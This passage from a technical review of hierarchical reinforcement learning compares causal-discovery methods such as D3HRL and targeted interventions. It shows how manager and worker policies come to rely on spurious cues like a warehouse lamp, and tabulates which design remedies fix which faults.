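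In the iron task, D3HRL's causal graph had an average of 3.4 wrong links when every effect took one step and 2 when the method allowed for delays of up to four steps. CDHRL, an earlier causal method, had 21.4 and 24. CDHRL was ahead early in training because indirect causes helped it explore, but it ended up behind because its unnecessary links made the subgoals harder to learn. These results show cleaner subgoals and better performance in the training tasks, but they don't include a test in which a familiar cue stops working.

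Khorasani, Salehkaleybar and colleagues (2025), in *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Targeted Causal Interventions*, rely more on deliberate experiments. Once their agent can reliably obtain wood, it can do so on purpose and observe what becomes possible. A pickaxe requires both wood and stone, so the agent discovers their link to the pickaxe only after trying them together. The agent prioritizes subgoals that seem to have a large effect on the final goal. Their method made 12.3 errors in the graph, compared with 19.8 for an earlier discovery method. It had far fewer extra links (6.3 against 15.6) but more missing ones (6.0 against 4.2). A missing link may be the more serious error for a manager, because it can hide a subgoal that the task requires.

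Experiments help because they can remove a correlation from the data. *Resolving Spurious Correlations in Causal Models of Environments via Interventions* (2020) gives the example of a rooster that crows before every sunrise. Making the rooster crow at midnight would show that its crowing doesn't cause the sunrise. The paper's method rewards an agent for interventions that test its causal model. In the Frozen T-Maze, a manager could test its location by ordering the worker into the unusual corridor. It couldn't test the warehouse lamp, because only the designers can change the lamp.

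D3HRL also assumes that the agent observes every relevant cause, and Khorasani and colleagues assume that their agent has access to all the variables of the environment. An abstraction that drops a cause breaks this assumption. If the encoder passes on the exact label, the lamp adds no information about the correct dock, and the test correctly rejects it. If the encoder drops the label, a lamp that indicates the correct dock 95% of the time carries about 0.49 nats of information, almost ten times the threshold, and the test would wrongly accept it as a cause.

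Blurring the label is enough to cause the same mistake. With 10% hidden errors in the label, the lamp still adds about 0.21. Causal discovery can therefore prevent a manager from using a redundant cue, but it can't make up for a faulty encoder. Zhao and colleagues also note that D3HRL struggles when delays vary at random, and that it doesn't yet work from images because it needs a state that divides into separate variables.

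### What each remedy can repair

Designers can make four broad kinds of change: give the manager more inputs, give it fewer, vary its tasks or let it decide more often. The table matches these changes to the faults from the warehouse tests.

| Fault | Richer inputs | Narrower inputs | More varied tasks | More frequent replanning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encoder blurs the label | Yes | Partly, by removing the lamp | Partly, if the lamp becomes less reliable than the blurred label | Partly, if the manager combines several readings |
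| Encoder makes the label hard to read | Yes, if the new input is easier to read | Yes, by removing the lamp | Usually | No |
| Manager follows the lamp although the label is easy to read | No | Yes, by removing the lamp | Yes | No |
| Worker follows the lamp | No | Yes, by removing the lamp from the worker's input | Yes, if the worker practises both orders with both lamp settings | No |
| An option fails | No | No | No | No |

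A broken option needs repair before anything else, since no change to the manager can make it work.

If the encoder has discarded the information needed to determine the label, only richer inputs can fully fix the problem. They require retraining and usually more data and computing. They also introduce new cues and can increase covariate shift. A learned input mask like the one in APES reduces that shift but may not remove a cue such as the lamp.

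Narrower inputs take little compute and worked well in Pong. But someone has to know which input to remove, and the agent loses any useful information that input carried.

More varied tasks can reduce reliance on a cue without anyone identifying it, provided the variation happens to make the cue unreliable. Someone must still build the tasks and make sure that the reward is right in unusual ones. Random variation may need a large share of distinguishing levels (about 10% in the two grid worlds), but an adversary can reduce the share needed. The agent must also keep learning from distinguishing episodes once they become rare. Training on advantages without normalisation helps with this, and comparing plans that differ in a single field can assign credit to the choice that mattered.

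More frequent replanning mainly fixes orders that have gone out of date because the worker slipped or the situation changed, rather than reliance on a cue. If the manager follows a lamp that stays on the wrong side throughout the episode, it will give the same wrong order at every decision. In an episode of 1,000 steps, a manager that decides every 10 steps instead of every 100 makes 100 decisions instead of 10, which takes a lot of compute if the manager is a large language model. Closer subgoals also make the manager more sensitive to noise in the value function.
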